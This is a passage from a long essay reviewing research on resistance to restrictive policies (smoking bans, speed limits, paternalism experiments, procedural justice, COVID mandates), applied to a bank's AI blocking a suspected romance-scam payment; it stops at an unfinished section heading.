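Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, reached a similar conclusion from much more data. They first analysed surveys from 2005 and 2006 in which 49,674 people in 26 European countries rated their opposition to smoking bans. Belgium, Scotland and Spain were planning bans in indoor workplaces during the first survey and had introduced them by the second. Average opposition fell by 17% in Scotland and 6% in Belgium, but not significantly in Spain, according to Faunalytics' *Getting Past The Growing Pains Of Systemic Policy Change*.

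Spain's ban was partial, and Granulo and colleagues suspect that this prolonged the dispute. Their explanation fits Laurin's definition, since an incomplete ban is not absolute. But the sample of nearly 50,000 people is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because only three countries introduced a ban between the surveys, and they differ in many other ways. Opinion on smoking may also have been changing across Europe regardless of the bans. Many respondents did not smoke, so a ban took no option away from them.

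The Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025) describes the same decline in surveys around American seat-belt laws and stricter Dutch speed limits. The seat-belt laws most resemble the bank's block, because a seat belt mainly protects its wearer.

Granulo and colleagues ran six experiments with 4,629 people. Some participants read about a rule that would start in a year, and others about the same rule a year after it had started. In one experiment, 719 people in Britain read about a new tax on cars, alcohol or meat. In another, 244 people read about compulsory vaccination, and in a third, 809 Germans read about a motorway speed limit. The other three experiments, with 2,857 people in Britain, concerned a ban on driving to work. The vaccination studies by Sprengholz and colleagues share an author with these experiments and also had 4,629 participants, but the samples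 are different.

In every case, people were less angry with the government about the year-old rule. For vaccination and the motorway limit, this was true whatever they thought of vaccines or speed limits in general. Resistance was 16% lower on average across the experiments, like a drop from 3.5 to about 2.9 on the six-point scale, so many people were still annoyed. The tax results are also weaker evidence than the ban results, since someone who minds a tax on meat can still buy meat.

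### Attention to losses and gains

Granulo and colleagues think resistance falls because people's attention shifts. When a rule is about to start, people focus on what will change for them, such as having to stop driving to work. Once the rule is in place, they think more about what society gains, such as cleaner air.

The experiments on the commuting ban tested this. In the first, people who imagined the ban as a future event said they thought more about personal losses than people who imagined it as a year old. This shows only that attention and resistance are correlated. The second and third experiments are better evidence that attention affects resistance, because the researchers changed what people thought about. In the second, half of the participants had to write about what they personally would lose, and they reported more resistance. In the third, half read about the benefits to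 society that the government hoped for, and they reported less resistance, including when the ban had not yet begun.

Attention and rationalization are different explanations. A person who has rationalized the ban now values driving to work less. If her attention has only shifted, she still values it as much but rarely thinks about it, so a reminder could make her angry again. The writing exercise suggests that reminders do have this effect. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) also found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nobody had drawn their attention to the restriction, or when they were too mentally occupied to think about it.

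A fraud victim's resistance to her bank's block may not fade in this way. A commuter may get used to the train, but a victim who tries to pay every week is refused every week, and each refusal reminds her of what she has lost. The bank can't easily point to a gain for society either, because the main gain from stopping her payment is that she keeps her savings, which she doesn't believe are in danger. If the bank tells her that the block also spares her children from having to support her, it is asking her to accept the block partly for their sake, and no longer purely for her own good.

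Reactance does not always fade quickly, either. *New Directions in Reactance Research* describes a study in which people spent one week trying to meet a healthy-eating goal. Their reactance was just as high a week later, and the effects on attitudes and behaviour lasted up to four months. Laurin and colleagues could say that the goal was never an absolute restriction, since participants could presumably ignore it.

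### The Welsh speed limit

A participant who reads about a year-old ban may infer from its survival that it works, or that the people who predicted disaster were wrong, but she hasn't lived under it herself. Surveys of people subject to real laws avoid that problem, but researchers who study only laws that have lasted long enough for people to get used to them will miss those that resistance defeated. Germany's 2023 law against new gas heating, for instance, caused such a backlash that the current government is trying to undo it, according to Mother Jones (2026).

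Wales made a real speed-limit change like the one in the students' experiment, and public opinion did not move as Laurin and colleagues would predict. In July 2022 the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, voted to lower the default limit on streets with closely spaced lights from 30 to 20 miles per hour, starting on 17 September 2023. Senedd Research's *20mph in Wales* (2023) reports polls from before the change took effect. In November 2020, 80% of people said they would support a 20mph limit where they lived. In September 2022, after the law had passed, 60% favoured the government's plan. Just before the change, support was 31% in one poll and 46% in another.

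Opposition was still high about ten months after the limit began, when 72% of people opposed it and 24% supported it, according to YouGov's *Seven in ten Welsh people oppose the default 20mph speed limit*. Four in ten drivers said they broke it most or all of the time. In early 2026, a poll for the BBC, reported in Dafydd and Thomas's *'We're not speed freaks'*, found 54% against and 30% in favour. That might be the beginning of the predicted decline, but different companies ran the polls, so the comparison is rough.

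The limit may well have helped, though other causes may have contributed. The Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall* reports that casualties on 20mph and 30mph roads were 35% lower in April to June 2026 than in the same months of 2023. But many people did not believe in the benefit. In YouGov's poll, about half thought the limit made pedestrians safer, and as many thought it made drivers less safe as thought it made them safer.

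Laurin and colleagues could reasonably reply that the Welsh limit was never absolute. Almost half a million people signed a petition against it, several councils returned roads to 30mph, and some parties promised to scrap it. Members of the Senedd were still voting on abolition in the autumn of 2026, when they rejected it by 51 votes to 37 (Groves, 2026, *Senedd Members reject Reform bid to scrap 20mph speed limits*). Because repeal remained possible, people had reason to keep resisting.

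This reply could make the theory impossible to disprove. Resistance itself makes a law look likely to fall, so psychologists could decide afterwards that any law people kept fighting was not absolute. To test the theory fairly, they would have to ask people early on how likely they think a restriction is to last, then see whether those who expect it to last come to accept it. Laurin moved in this direction by asking Americans how real the Trump presidency felt to them.

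### Acceptance or resignation

If the customer stops calling the bank, she may have decided that the block was sensible or that calling is useless.

People's willingness to protest depends partly on whether they expect to succeed. *The politics of anger* (Policy & Politics, 2025) summarizes a case study by Kuhlmann and Starke of protests against a French pension reform. They found that the protesters were angry about losing pension rights and believed they could change the outcome because earlier protests had worked. Someone equally angry but without that hope might have stayed home, and an observer counting protesters would then have mistaken her for a supporter of the reform.

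In 1975 Camille Wortman and Brehm proposed a model in which a person who expects to have control tries harder at first when she loses it, and reactance gives way to helplessness only if she keeps failing. According to Thoits, who studied how people cope with events they can't control, experiments on whether such events make people give up or try harder have produced inconsistent results.

*Reactance and Helplessness Following Exposure to Unsolvable Problems* (1988) reports an experiment that fits the model. Students tried to solve one impossible problem, four impossible problems or none, and then did a different task. After one impossible problem, students who tended to blame themselves for bad events were more frustrated and hostile than those who tended to blame other causes, and they did better on the next task. After four, the students who tended to blame themselves felt more incompetent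 and did worse. This result gives less reason to expect a customer who thinks the bank has made a mistake to go from anger to helplessness, because she will blame the bank.

A customer who is resigned to a block may behave the same as one who has rationalized it, but only the second has come to think better of it. Resignation alone therefore can't explain the results of the speed-limit and phone experiments, because participants who faced a law that was certain to take effect rated lower speed limits more favorably and phoning while driving as less important. Resignation could explain more of what Granulo and colleagues found, because three of their six experiments measured only anger at the government, and people who have given up may be less angry too.

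What victims do after a restriction is lifted would be better evidence of whether their resistance had faded than their answers to any questionnaire. Singapore's restriction orders eventually lapse, so researchers could see who goes back to paying. A victim who resumes her transfers the next morning was only waiting for the order to end. If she doesn't resume them, she may have changed her mind, or the swindler may have moved on.

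### Sour grapes

Even sincere approval may not show that a restriction was right. In a fable retold by La Fontaine, a hungry fox can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green to eat. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, the philosopher Jon Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences.

Elster was criticizing the form of utilitarianism that judges an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox seems to do him no harm if he thinks they are sour. Elster objects that the fox thinks they are sour only because he is sure he can't have them, so one can't justify keeping them from him by pointing out that he doesn't want them. Elster adds in the preface to *Sour Grapes* that if people could adapt to anything, then anything one did to them would satisfy their preferences, and their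 satisfaction would be no guide to what one should do.

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that for Elster, this adaptation happens without the person being aware of it, to ease the pain of wanting something out of reach. This differs from deliberately learning to want less, as when a customer who knows she is drawn to risky investments trains herself to lose interest in them.

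Rationalization, as Laurin and colleagues describe it, closely resembles the fox's reasoning, so the restricted person's later judgment is a less useful test of whether a restriction helped her. Suppose the customer says a year later that she is glad the bank stopped her. Her approval is good evidence that the block helped if she gives it because the police showed her that the man had used the same photographs and story on six other women. It is poor evidence if she has learned nothing new about him and merely got used to the block, since she might have come to approve of a mistaken block in the same way.

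### What this implies for a powerful AI

One AI system might block certain payments at a single bank, where a determined customer could still pay through another bank. A second might block the same payments at every bank, crypto exchange and payment app in the country, and never reverse a decision. If Laurin and colleagues are right, the second system might meet less resistance, because people would be more inclined to decide that they never much wanted to make the payment. Brehm's original theory predicts that it would meet more, at least until people give up, because it removes a larger share of their freedom.

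Nobody seems to have run this comparison with an AI system, and there are reasons to doubt that the findings about laws would carry over. An AI would block a payment without notice, whereas a law usually follows months of debate. Laurin and colleagues suspected that people would not rationalize even an absolute restriction if it was too sudden or too abhorrent, such as a government announcing that it would arrange all marriages from today. A woman who believes she is engaged might find it nearly as bad if an AI cut her off from her fiancé.

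Any calm could also end abruptly. Laurin and colleagues suggested that their findings might help explain the uprisings then spreading through the Middle East. People who saw their government as permanent may have rationalized its decisions until similar governments fell elsewhere, and then become angry about restrictions they had lived with for years. Similarly, the second system's customers might be quiet until one of them found a way around it and told the others.

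Even if these customers stopped complaining, they would not have consented, because consent has to come before a restriction applies and they would have adjusted to one already imposed on them. The system's operators could not take a low number of complaints as evidence that it was blocking the right payments, because a system that wrongly blocked thousands of harmless payments might get just as few.

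## The view that people weigh the benefit against the control they lose

Economists tend to treat control as one of many things people value, and expect people such as the bank customer to give up some of it for enough money or safety. Reactance theory does not include this trade-off between control and a good outcome. The weighing view also differs from rationalization, because a customer who thinks the block is worthwhile can accept it immediately, without having to get used to it.

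*Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI help in negotiations, similarly describes people's willingness to adopt AI as a trade-off between better results and a sense of control.

### The customer's calculation

Suppose the payment is £10,000. If the man is a swindler, the block saves her all of it. If he is genuine, the block costs her whatever helping him was worth to her, say £3,000. Deciding for herself is also worth something, say £500. If p is the chance, in her own eyes, that he is a swindler, she should accept the block when

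10,000p > 3,000(1 − p) + 500

This is true when p is above about 27%. If she placed no value on deciding for herself, the threshold would be 23%. A customer who sees only a 5% chance that her fiancé is a swindler will object either way.

With these numbers, her beliefs about the man matter much more than how highly she values control. If she is weighing the benefit against the control she loses, good evidence that he is a swindler should end most of her resistance, even though the block stays in place. If Brehm is right, she should still resent the bank for deciding for her.

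### What people pay to choose for themselves

In *The Intrinsic Value of Choice* (2017), Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, Cass Sunstein and Tali Sharot tested whether people would give up money to keep control. Participants tried to win money, or avoid losing it, by choosing between two shapes themselves or delegating the choice to an adviser. They delegated less often than would have earned them the most money, both when they stood to gain and when they stood to lose.

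Suppose a participant picks the right shape 60% of the time, her adviser picks it 70% of the time, and a right pick pays £10. She earns £6 on average by choosing for herself and £7 by delegating. If she knows these odds and still chooses for herself, she gives up an average of £1, or about 14% of what she would have earned by delegating. With an adviser who is right 90% of the time, she would give up £3. Researchers can improve the adviser until she delegates, which shows how much she is willing to give up to keep control.

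The calculation fails if she overrates her own skill. If she wrongly thinks she is right 75% of the time, she keeps the choice because she expects to earn more, and isn't paying for control. David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler accounted for this in *The Control Premium* (2014) by asking participants how likely they and a partner were to answer quiz questions correctly, then letting them bet on either person. Based on their own estimates, participants should have bet on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time. On average, they gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings to control their own payoff.

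If the customer gave up the same share of her £10,000, control would be worth £800 to £1,500 to her, and she would accept the block once she put the chance of fraud at 29% to 35%. Nobody knows whether a share measured on quiz bets applies to life savings. The participants also paid to keep a choice that nobody was trying to take away, and people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

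### Better results or the final say

Three experiments with 1,192 people in Britain separately varied the benefit of a decision and people's control over it. Participants imagined that an algorithm or a human expert was investing their money or choosing a date for them. The investment would return either 20% or 2%, and the date was either a 92% or a 57% match. Some participants had the final say, while others read that the decision would go ahead automatically and they could not influence it. Participants then rated how far they accepted the decision on a seven-point scale.

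In the first investment experiment, having the final say raised acceptance by 0.83 points, while a higher return raised it by 0.64. When the experiment was repeated, the increases were 0.72 and 0.49 points. For dating, a better match raised acceptance more than having the final say did, by 1.14 points compared with 0.94. Whether the decision came from a human or an algorithm mattered much less.

Both benefit and control therefore matter to people, as the weighing view predicts. The researchers found no sign that a high benefit made people care less about control. People who expected a 20% return minded losing the final say about as much as people who expected 2%. If the same is true of a bank's block, a larger benefit would outweigh her dislike of losing control but not remove it.

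Surprisingly, having the final say mattered more than a tenfold difference in returns. This is probably because each participant saw only one offer, and a 2% return looks less disappointing without a 20% return to compare it with.

In three further experiments with 841 people, Schaap and Bosse (2025, *Beyond algorithm aversion*) asked participants to rate their preference on a seven-point scale from a human expert to an algorithm. Each offered a high or low benefit and either did or did not leave participants the final say. The table shows how much of the variation in people's answers each factor explained, for all six experiments. Where it gives a range, the two figures are for the algorithm's offer and the expert's.

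| Experiment | Benefit | Final say |
|---|---|---|
| Investing, one offer | 4% | 7% |
| Investing, one offer (repeat) | 3% | 5% |
| Dating, one offer | 13% | 8% |
| Investing, two offers | 20–26% | 1–2% |
| Investing a real £1, two offers | 21–25% | under 1% |
| Dating, two offers | 8–10% | 13–15% |

The side-by-side investment experiment allows a rough estimate of how much control is worth to people. Raising an agent's return from 3% to 21% shifted preferences towards it by 2.1 to 2.4 points, and giving people the final say shifted them by 0.5 to 0.7. If preferences rise steadily with returns, the final say was worth about 4 to 6 percentage points of return, or £4 to £6 on every £100 invested. In the dating experiment, giving people the final say shifted preferences by 1.7 points, more than the 1.2 to 1.3 points from raising the accuracy of the match from 75% to 95%.

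When participants had a real £1 to invest, the final say had no significant effect. This is only weak evidence that people care less about control once money is at stake, because the final say only let participants call off the investment, keep their £1 and give up a predicted profit of 3p or 21p. With 210 participants, the experiment could also have been too small to detect an effect the size of the one in the imagined version.

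Schaap and Bosse suggest that control matters more in dating because it is less clear what counts as a good result, and because a bad match may threaten people's sense of who they are. The romance scam involves both money and dating. The bank sees a financial decision, in which a customer should readily give up control for a better result, but the customer sees a decision about the man she is going to marry. Participants also gave control more weight relative to returns when they saw only one offer, and she faces a single block, with no second offer to compare.

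Surveys about control over AI often measure whether people want a human in charge, not whether they want that human to be the person affected. Someone applying for a loan, for instance, has no more control over a bank clerk than over the bank's software. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), which measured support for human control in this general sense, reports that the share of answers in favour of keeping AI out of a decision altogether rose from 18% before the boom to 25.5% after it.

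### Deciding for a mistaken stranger

People may also value letting others control their own choices. Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *Free to Fail?*, asked more than 14,000 Americans to decide for a stranger who was about to make a mistake. The stranger could take $4 for certain or a gamble with an even chance of $10 or nothing. He was going to gamble because he had the odds wrong, but he would have wanted the $4 if he had known the true odds. The researchers told the participants all this.

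Some participants could tell the stranger the correct odds and let him choose, while others could take away his choice and give him the $4. The researchers carried out one in five of the decisions with real money. Either intervention would leave him with the $4 he really wanted, so people who cared only about the result should have been equally willing to intervene in either case. In the first of two experiments, about 87% of those who could inform the stranger did so, but only about 32% of those who could remove his choice did.

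Participants behaved much the same whether the stranger had miscalculated the odds or received bad information. Republicans also behaved much like other participants. Bartling and colleagues suggest that political arguments over paternalism may be more about whether policies work than about how much people value freedom.

In the second experiment, 82.5% informed the stranger and 35.4% removed his choice. A further group had to assign him either the $4 or the gamble, with no way of leaving the decision to him, and 69.8% assigned the $4. From these figures, the researchers estimated how many people held each attitude:

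- The 35.4% who removed the choice are welfarists, who care only about how well the stranger does, and who think the $4 is better for him.
- The 17.5% who would not even inform him are also welfarists, but think the gamble is better for him. This isn't absurd, since the gamble pays $5 on average.
- Subtracting the 35.4% who would impose the $4 from the 69.8% who think it better leaves 34.4% who think it better but would not impose it. These are libertarian paternalists.
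- The remaining 12.7% would inform him even though they think the gamble is better for him. Neither label fits them.

Welfarists therefore make up 52.9% of the population by this estimate, but libertarian paternalists determine which policies have majority support. Informing the stranger is favoured by 82.5%, which would fall to 48.1% without their support. If they stopped objecting to removing his choice, support for removing it would rise from 35.4% to 69.8%. So a government could find a majority for warnings and a majority against bans, even though fewer than half of voters value freedom of choice for its own sake.

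The estimates depend on comparing different groups, since no participant made more than one of these decisions. They also depend on participants having believed what they read. Someone who suspected that the stranger might notice his mistake without help would have a reason to leave him alone that is unrelated to freedom.

A larger problem for the weighing view is that the researchers define a libertarian paternalist as someone who would never remove a choice, however large the benefit. If a third of Americans are like that, then a third of Americans don't weigh the benefit against the loss of control. But the experiment offered only one benefit, a few dollars' worth of protection from a mistake. Many people who would not overrule a stranger for that might do it to save his house. The researchers would have to keep raising the stakes to distinguish people who need a large benefit before they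 remove a choice from people who would never remove one.

The preference for informing people also appears outside the United States. *Paternalism Across the World* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues) surveyed about 60,000 people in 58 countries and found that they generally preferred soft interventions to hard ones. This preference was stronger where people had more economic security and a stronger democratic tradition.

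People's willingness to restrict someone also depends on how much that person knows. In *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024), participants decided whether someone else could choose between a lottery and a safe amount. They intervened more than 60% less often when the other person fully knew the odds. Most seem to have seen ignorance as a reason to intervene, much as Mill did with the man on the damaged bridge.

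### Whose estimate of the benefit

Someone who restricts another person's options may think the benefit outweighs the lost control when the person restricted does not. To study how people judge what is good for someone else, Ambuehl and colleagues had 303 people in Cologne decide which payments another person could choose from. In one case the options were €15 in six months, €2 immediately plus €9 in six months, or €4 immediately plus €2 in six months. Taking money sooner always meant getting less in total.

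Participants removed the least patient option about a third of the time, although they could have left it available and advised against it. About 38% never removed an option. When participants restricted the other person, they said in 65% of cases that the restriction made him better off. One explained that he wanted to protect the other person from himself.

Participants' ideas of what was good for others resembled what they wanted for themselves. Those who were patient with their own money imposed more patience on other people. They also overestimated how many people would choose as they did. As a result, patient restrictors expected their stricter rules to get in people's way no more often than impatient restrictors expected their looser rules to. Similarly, lighter drinkers were more in favour of raising alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country.

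People who restricted someone else's choices took some account of that person. They were stricter with people who described themselves as impatient and regretful than with people who were impatient and happy about it. Grossmann likewise found that restrictors gave their own preference and the other person's about equal weight. Those restrictors also leaned towards safety, imposing the safe amount in 79.6% of cases where both people preferred it, but the lottery in only 52.2% of cases where both preferred the lottery.

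The staff who set the threshold for a bank's AI system might make the same mistakes. If they would never send £10,000 to someone they had not met, they may set the threshold low and expect few customers to mind. They would sincerely believe the benefit outweighed the lost control, but a customer who disagreed could be weighing the two just as carefully.

People who set rules for others may therefore underestimate how much those others will object. *Free to choose or free to lose* reports that, in Denmark and across nine Western democracies, the people whom paternalistic policies target oppose paternalism more than other people do. They may have more control to lose, or see less benefit. A smoker could think both that a smoking ban takes more control from her than from a non-smoker and that the danger of smoking is exaggerated.

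### What full compensation would reveal

The experiments on benefit and control show that people value control, but not how they react when someone takes it away, because none of the experiments removed a valued option from the person whose reaction they measured. Schaap and Bosse's participants chose between two agents, and someone who picks an agent that leaves her no final say has still made that choice herself. Bartling and colleagues' participants decided what would happen to somebody else.

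A better test would compensate people for what they lose. Suppose a bank wants to hold a customer's large payments for three days and promises to cover any loss from the delay. If she believes the promise and still dislikes the hold, she must value something besides the money, such as deciding for herself. That would disprove the idea that people care only about results, but not the weighing view, because on that view people can value control for its own sake.

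The bank could then find out that price with a method Ambuehl and colleagues used on restrictors. Each restrictor chose repeatedly between leaving another person a full set of options and giving him a smaller set, with between 5 cents and €1 added to or taken from his payment. The amount at which a well-meaning restrictor switched showed how much she thought the restriction helped or hurt him. The bank could offer a customer similar choices between an ordinary account and one with a three-day hold plus a monthly payment. If she switched at £20 a month, that payment would make up for everything she disliked about the hold, including the loss of control.

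Next, researchers would randomly divide customers with the same price into two groups. One group could accept or decline the hold and £20, while the other would have both imposed on them. If people only weigh benefit against control, the second group should have no more reason to resist than the first, because £20 covers their loss. If they complained more, or looked for ways around the hold more often, they would be objecting to the imposition itself, perhaps out of reactance or because they thought the bank had no right to impose it. If the two groups behaved alike, that would be strong evidence against reactance theory, at least for restrictions of this kind.

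Researchers would have to measure beforehand the price each customer puts on control. Otherwise, they could explain any resistance afterwards by saying that the customer must have valued control more than expected. They would also need to count the people who refuse the hold at any price, because the weighing view explains little about people who won't trade.

Uhl's experiment on getting up early seems to be the closest anyone has come to this comparison. The students who chose to bind themselves needed no payment to accept the restriction, so by their own reckoning they lost nothing by it. Uhl detected disapproval of interference even among these students, which hints at an objection that compensation would not remove.

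## The view that resistance depends on who restricts and by what procedure

Suppose two banks block the same payment. At the first, the customer sees a message that her payment has failed. At the second, an employee phones her, asks about the man she is trying to pay, tells her why the bank is suspicious and explains how to appeal. Both banks protect her savings equally by stopping the payment, but researchers who study legitimacy expect her to resist the second bank less.

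The American psychologist Tom Tyler developed this view from research on why people obey the law. Tyler argues that people judge an authority by how it makes decisions as well as by what it decides. They want a chance to give their side (voice), decisions based on the facts and the same rules for everyone (neutrality), respectful treatment, and reason to believe the authority means well (trustworthy motives). Researchers call these procedural justice. An authority that provides it gains legitimacy, which means people have confidence in it and feel they ought to obey it. They are therefore more willing to accept decisions that go against them.

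The phone call also has effects that the other views can explain. Hearing why the bank is suspicious may convince the customer that the block benefits her, and an appeal gives her back some control. A fair test of Tyler's view would have to offer the explanation and the appeal at each bank.

### Why people obey the law

In 1984 Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and drunk driving, and a year later interviewed 804 of them again. Tyler wanted to know whether people obeyed because they feared being caught, because they thought the offence immoral, or because they saw the police and courts as legitimate. *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler's short summary of this research, reports that both legitimacy and morality influenced compliance. It also notes that some Americans see nothing wrong with illegal parking or copying software.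 Morality gives those people no reason to obey, so their obedience depends more on whether they see the authorities as legitimate. The bank customer is in the same position, because she sees nothing wrong with sending money to her fiancé.

Later research found the same pattern. Across 64 studies from 1990 to 2018, people who thought the authorities acted fairly also tended to see them as legitimate and to obey the law, though the strength of these correlations varied widely.

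The main criticism is that correlations can't show what causes what. Someone who has always liked the police may say that officers are fair, that they deserve obedience and that she never speeds, even if none of these beliefs caused the others. Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith (2020), in *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, object that researchers have often treated the correlation as proof that fair treatment creates legitimacy. Nagin and Telep, in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, looked for evidence of the whole sequence, in which a policy makes officers behave more fairly, people come to see them as more legitimate, and crime falls as a result. They had found no convincing evidence in 2017, and several newer studies did not change their minds.

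In reply to the 2017 criticism, Tyler argued that experiments in other fields give enough support to go ahead with police reform. Laboratory experiments increasingly find that seeing officers act fairly improves people's opinion of them, but it is unclear how far this applies to real encounters. *The limits of procedural justice* also reports little evidence that fair procedure increases cooperation more than fair outcomes do.

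The same paper warns that a tactic still needs moral scrutiny even if it wins compliance. A bank could train an AI to listen patiently and apologize warmly, and customers might then put up with more mistaken blocks.

### Control that people accept

Schnedler and Vadovic (2007) avoided the problem of correlation by varying the circumstances of a restriction in an economics experiment. In *Legitimacy of Control*, they had students at the University of Mannheim play a game as bosses and workers. A worker started with 120 points, worth 10 cents each, and could give some to his boss, who received two points for every point given. The boss could first force him to give at least 10 points. Each worker decided how much he would give with the minimum and without it.

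About 37% of workers gave less when the boss imposed the minimum, and 18% cut their gift by ten points or more. The boss lost about 7 points on average from this reaction. Economists call such losses the hidden costs of control because a boss focused only on stopping the stingiest workers will overlook the goodwill she loses from the others.

Schnedler and Vadovic then tried two changes. In one version, the boss had an even chance of facing a computer program that always gave as little as possible, and had to choose whether to impose the minimum before finding out. In the other, the boss started with 20 points and the worker with 110, and the worker could take points as well as give them. The possible final amounts were the same as in the original game, but the minimum now only stopped the worker from taking points the boss already owned. The hidden costs were significantly lower in both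 versions.

The researchers' explanation is that a worker gives about as much as he thinks his boss expects, because he would feel guilty giving less. When a boss imposes a minimum on him alone, he concludes that she expects little of him, and gives little. A minimum that might be meant for a computer, or that guards against theft, is less insulting.

By this reasoning, the customer should mind a block less if it applies to every payment of that kind and doesn't single her out as gullible. Workers were also more tolerant of bosses who were protecting their own points from theft, even though a bank's self-interest seemed earlier to be a reason for distrust. A bank that has to refund scam victims might therefore meet less resistance if it admits that it is protecting its own money than if it insists that it only wants what is best for the customer. This is a guess, because no boss in the game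 restricted a worker for the worker's own good.

### Trust in government and compulsory vaccination

Pandemic surveys are closer to the bank's block, because they concern rules that partly protect the people who have to follow them. Schmelz (2020), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, asked 4,799 Germans how far they agreed with taking five precautions, once if the government strongly recommended them and once if it made them compulsory and checked compliance.

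Depending on the precaution, between 25% and 40% of respondents agreed with it less if it was compulsory than if it was voluntary. The share was largest for a contact-tracing app, which 36% fully agreed to use if it was voluntary but only 18% if it was compulsory. Six weeks after the government launched a voluntary app, people had installed it on about 37% of suitable phones, close to the share who had fully agreed to use one.

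As the legitimacy view predicts, people who distrusted the government were more averse to compulsion for all five precautions, but the differences were small. For masks, travel and social contacts, people one standard deviation higher in distrust were only 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations more averse to compulsion.

People who trusted *other people* also minded compulsion more. Schmelz suggests that they expected their neighbours to cooperate anyway, so they took a compulsory rule as a sign that the government did not trust its citizens. Workers in the Mannheim game seem to have reacted similarly to the minimum.

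Older people from East Germany minded compulsion less than older people from the West, except for masks. This is hard to explain on the legitimacy view, because East Germany was an unfair dictatorship that spied on its citizens and stopped them from leaving. Older East Germans may have been used to compulsion, which fits the idea that resistance fades with time.

Schmelz and Bowles (2021), in *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, followed 2,653 Germans from spring to autumn 2020. The share who fully agreed to get vaccinated under a mandate fell from 44% to 28%, although daily infections had risen fifteenfold. Willingness to get vaccinated voluntarily barely changed.

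In the autumn survey, trust in public institutions was the best predictor of agreement to compulsory vaccination. People whose trust was one standard deviation higher were, on average, over a third of a standard deviation higher in agreement. When Schmelz and Bowles compared changes in each person's trust and agreement between the two surveys, the association was less than a third as large. Most of the correlation may therefore come from lasting differences between people. For example, someone who grew up suspicious of everyone outside the family might distrust both governments and vaccines.

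Falling trust can't explain the drop from 44% to 28% either, because average trust stayed high. Schmelz and Bowles conclude that people had become more opposed to compulsion itself. They also found that distrustful people were more likely to think the vaccine was ineffective and a mandate restricted their freedom. These two beliefs accounted for much of the link between trust and agreement. So trust may matter largely because it affects what people think they will gain and lose, which is consistent with the weighing view.

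Schmelz and Bowles (2022), in *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, report that of 2,018 people who answered all three surveys, the third in May 2021, 3.3% opposed voluntary vaccination every time and 16.5% opposed compulsory vaccination every time. Three-quarters of those who always opposed compulsory vaccination had been willing to get vaccinated voluntarily in at least one survey, so most of them were objecting to the mandate more than to the vaccine. People whose trust in institutions had grown were more likely to move from opposition to willingness, with or without a mandate.

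Trust doesn't seem to reduce resistance to some restrictions. In *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, Schmelz and Bowles (2026) found that Germans who trusted public institutions objected about as much as others did to compulsory limits on eating meat and heating their living rooms. They call these rules invasive because they affect a person's body. Being blocked from helping a fiancé might feel just as personal, even if the customer has trusted the bank for years.

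### AI in government and at work

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked how people feel when a government hands decisions to AI. Each of 1,198 people in Britain read three descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare benefits and bail. In some descriptions, human officials did the work, and in others, an AI system did routine parts of it with clear benefits. Some of the AI descriptions added one of three problems: the government would come to depend on the AI and lose the skills to replace it, people could not properly challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them.

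When participants read only about the benefits, their trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. But their sense of losing control also rose, by 0.36 points. They apparently welcomed the better service but were also uneasy about it.

The three problems had much larger effects. The sense of losing control averaged 4.14 among people who read about human officials, 5.36 among those who read that AI decisions were hard to challenge, and 5.43 for each of the other two problems. Trust in government was lower than among people who read about human officials, and about two-thirds or more of participants wanted the state to use less AI.

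An AI whose decisions nobody can challenge or understand gives people little voice and no way to check that it is neutral, so these results fit Tyler's view. But the description of human officials mentioned no problems. People might have been just as alarmed to read that a human official's decisions were secret and final. The results are therefore better evidence that people dislike unaccountable decisions than that they dislike AI.

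The result for dependence is harder to reconcile with rationalization. Laurin and colleagues would expect people to come to accept something permanent, but participants who read that the government could not easily go back felt much less in control, possibly because the system was still hypothetical. Wuttke and colleagues asked about control over government decisions in general, so a participant could report losing control without losing any of her own options.

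In a 2023 field experiment, researchers hired American workers through Amazon's online labour market, and 1,502 of them completed the final survey. Either an algorithm or a named member of staff supposedly judged each worker's suitability and assigned them to a task paying $3 or a less attractive one paying $1. In fact, the assignments were random and the two tasks were identical.

Workers assigned by the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort. Several days later, though, they supported using algorithms for public decisions, such as granting parole or allocating food stamps, as much as other workers did. This was true even of those the algorithm had turned down for the better-paid task. Similarly, a customer who is furious with her bank's AI might hang up on it without wanting it banned by law.

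What workers read about AI made more difference. Each worker rated eight expert comments, which were mostly positive about AI for some workers, mostly negative for others, and about fashion for the rest. Those who read the positive comments were later 12 percentage points more likely than those who read about fashion to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, while those who read the negative comments were 8 points less likely. Opinions on using AI to grant parole, which had little support to begin with, hardly changed.

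Workers whom an AI controls every day may react more strongly. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) surveyed 435 European crowdworkers (people who do small paid jobs online) three times. Those who felt more closely watched by algorithms trusted the system less, thought it less fair and worried more about privacy. These views predicted whether they intended to comply with the surveillance, alter it or resist it.

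The loss of trust and fairness was worse when workers felt that the system took their work out of context. A bank's AI may give the same impression if it rates a payment as suspicious without any information about the two years of phone calls behind it. But the same feeling made workers worry less about privacy, perhaps because a system with less context about a person seems less intrusive. If so, a bank can't fix both complaints at once, because its AI would have to read the customer's messages to take her relationship into account.

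van Zoonen and colleagues measured intentions, and surveillance does not itself remove an option. Their results still suggest that workers judge an algorithm by much the same standards of fairness that Tyler found people apply to police officers.

### Who could authorize a protective AI

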